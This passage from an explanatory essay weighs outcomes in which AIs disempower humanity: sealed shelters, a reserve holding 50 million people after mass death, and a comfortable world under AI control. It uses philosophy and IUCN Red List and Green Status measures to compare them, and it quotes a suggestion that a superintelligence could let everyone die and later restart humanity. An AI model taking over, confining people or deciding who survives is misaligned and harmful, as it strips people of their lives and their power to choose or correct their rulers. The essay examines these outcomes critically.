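None of the versions described survivors who could never recover. In the reminder they might recover, and in the version with the wonderful future they would. If people find extinction uniquely bad because it destroys the future, they should see less difference between extinction and survival in the shelters once they learn that nobody will ever leave. But this is a prediction, and some people might feel that having any survivors at all makes a great difference.

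*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what people would miss. Among 185 American and 143 Chinese participants, 69% and 70% respectively said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, while 7% and 9% said it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to meet a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died.

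When some people survive, some of these reasons can apply without the others. Shelters with a good library could preserve much of human knowledge, but nearly as many people would have died as in an extinction. In the comfortable world, nobody would have died and no knowledge would have been lost, but people might still feel they had failed their descendants by giving away a choice that was not theirs alone.

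### Harm, continuity and suffering

Some philosophers hold that an event can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what happens to the people who die, and the absence of later generations harms nobody. The shelters are then only slightly better than extinction, since they save 5,000 of eight billion people. The reserve saves 50 million, which is an enormous number but still leaves more than 99% dead.

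The comfortable world, by contrast, has no deaths to count, and people who are now poor or ill would be better off in it. How the reserve came about would also matter. If humanity had shrunk to 50 million over several centuries because people chose to have fewer children, the population would be the same, but nobody need have been harmed.

Others value the continuation of humanity for its own sake. *Ethics of existential risk* lists Ord's five grounds for protecting humanity, which concern the future, the present, the past, civilizational virtues, and humanity's possible significance in the cosmos. An obligation to the past might be to continue what earlier generations began. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that if people knew humanity would end soon after their deaths, many of their projects would lose their point. A cancer researcher, for example, works partly for patients not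 yet born.

The strongest reason to value a very small number of survivors is continuity, because even 5,000 people would keep alive a few human traditions that would otherwise be lost with all the rest. But it also matters which traditions survive. About half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have fewer than 10,000 speakers. If the AIs chose people for the reserve at random, they would take one person in 160, leaving each of these languages with about 60 speakers or fewer. Most languages would have no speakers in the shelters.

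*Endgame Philosophy* criticizes Bostrom on related grounds. Bostrom's essay classifies genocide as a "local terminal risk" because the rest of humanity goes on. The chapter argues that this is callous and that those who commit genocide also try to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human. It cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration, and see themselves as living after an apocalypse.

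Bostrom's distinction is still useful because it matters whether anyone is left to recover. But the criticism exposes a weakness in considering only humanity as a whole. The near-destruction of the Great Andamanese, for example, would not register in any measure of humanity's long-term potential. Likewise, an observer could record that humanity survived in the reserve, even though thousands of societies had ended.

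Finally, survival could be worse than extinction. Greaves notes that views that give strong priority to preventing suffering are less likely to treat extinction as bad. On any view that adds up welfare, if the misery in people's lives outweighs what makes them worthwhile, every additional survivor and century makes the total worse. A thousand years of misery in the shelters would involve about 62,000 people, while a billion years on a badly run reserve would involve 625 trillion.

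Durability is therefore an advantage only if life in the shelters is good. Life in a small or confined population need not be bad, since people could still have friends, music and children. But if conditions got worse, people without power could not leave or change the rules. Even a kind owner would be a risk for as long as the residents lived under him and could not remove him.

### How conservationists measure survival

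Conservationists have had to decide what counts as saving a species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) measures extinction risk and recovery separately. Its Red List classifies species by risk, from Least Concern through Critically Endangered to Extinct. Under its Green Status, introduced in 2021, a fully recovered species lives in every part of its natural range, including places from which people had removed it. In each part, it is viable (not in danger of dying out there) and performs its ecological functions, such as grazing or spreading seeds.

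The mountain gorilla shows why the difference between survival and recovery matters. The IUCN moved it from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 2018 as its numbers grew, but it is still far from recovered.

The two measures separate the three outcomes well, although the IUCN did not design them to judge human futures. Suppose the world consists of ten equal regions. In a simplified version of the Green Status, a region scores nothing if people are absent, a third of a point if they are only present, two-thirds if they are viable, and a full point if they are also functional.

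| Outcome | Red List category | Simplified recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters | Extinct in the Wild | 0% |
| Reserve | Critically Endangered for about 90 years, then possibly Least Concern | At most 10% |
| Comfortable world | Least Concern | 67–100% |

The Red List classifies species that survive only in captivity or cultivation as Extinct in the Wild. The European bison once survived only in captivity. People in sealed shelters would be in much the same position, even if they ran the shelters themselves.

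The reserve's rating would improve simply with time. The Red List counts a very steep fall in numbers as a sign of danger only if it happened within the past three generations or ten years, whichever is longer. About 90 years after the deaths, the loss of 99% of humanity would no longer count. If the population was stable and nothing plausibly threatened the reserve, people would qualify as a species of Least Concern, the category they are in now. That rating would be reasonable as a measure of extinction risk but a very poor description of what had happened to humanity. On the simplified recovery score, the reserve could never exceed 10%, because people would be absent from nine regions out of ten.

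The score for the comfortable world depends on what counts as the human equivalent of an ecological function. People there score 100% if living in families and towns is enough, but 67% if the function also includes governing themselves. Conservationists face a milder version of this problem with animals that live in the right places but depend on feeding and guards.

For such cases, the Green Status also measures conservation dependence, which estimates how far a species would decline over the next ten years if people stopped protecting it. Recovery potential estimates how much the species could regain within a century. Both the reserve and the comfortable world might depend heavily on the AIs' protection. Their recovery potential would be zero if the AIs never gave anything back, and this loss of potential is close to what Ord means by an existential catastrophe.

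### Persistence as a standard of success

Anaerobes are still abundant after 2.4 billion years, so by the standard of persistence they did extremely well. One might think people would have no reason to object if they could expect the same.

But persistence is a standard that biologists apply to lineages from outside. A microbe in the mud doesn't know that its ancestors lived in the open, and it has no plans for confinement to frustrate. The success of a lineage also has little to do with how its members fare. As a lineage, the chicken has done better than almost any other bird, but hardly anyone would choose a chicken's life. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than any wild bird species, because people farm them.

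A lineage could persist even if every living person died. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one participant suggests that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the part of the first human society. The participant accepts that this would kill everyone now alive but thinks it would preserve the future of humanity. Gut bacteria similarly cross the open air as dormant spores, and for them survival is only the continuation of the lineage. But people about to die would have good reason to object, even if they were glad that someone would come after them.

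People do have reason to want humanity to at least survive. Without survivors there can be no recovery and no good lives. Survival is worth most when the future is uncertain. If people in the shelters had a 20% chance of returning to the surface and rebuilding, they would have kept about 20% of the value of humanity's future on the crude measure used above. Without that chance, they would have kept their own lives and those of their descendants, whose value would depend on what those lives were like.

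A modest existence is also not necessarily a failed one. Nothing suggests that the people of North Sentinel Island regard their small society as a catastrophe, and as far as outsiders can tell, they live as they choose. A reserve might offer its inhabitants much more land, better medicine and longer lives, but it would still differ from North Sentinel if they had not chosen to live there and could never choose another way of life.
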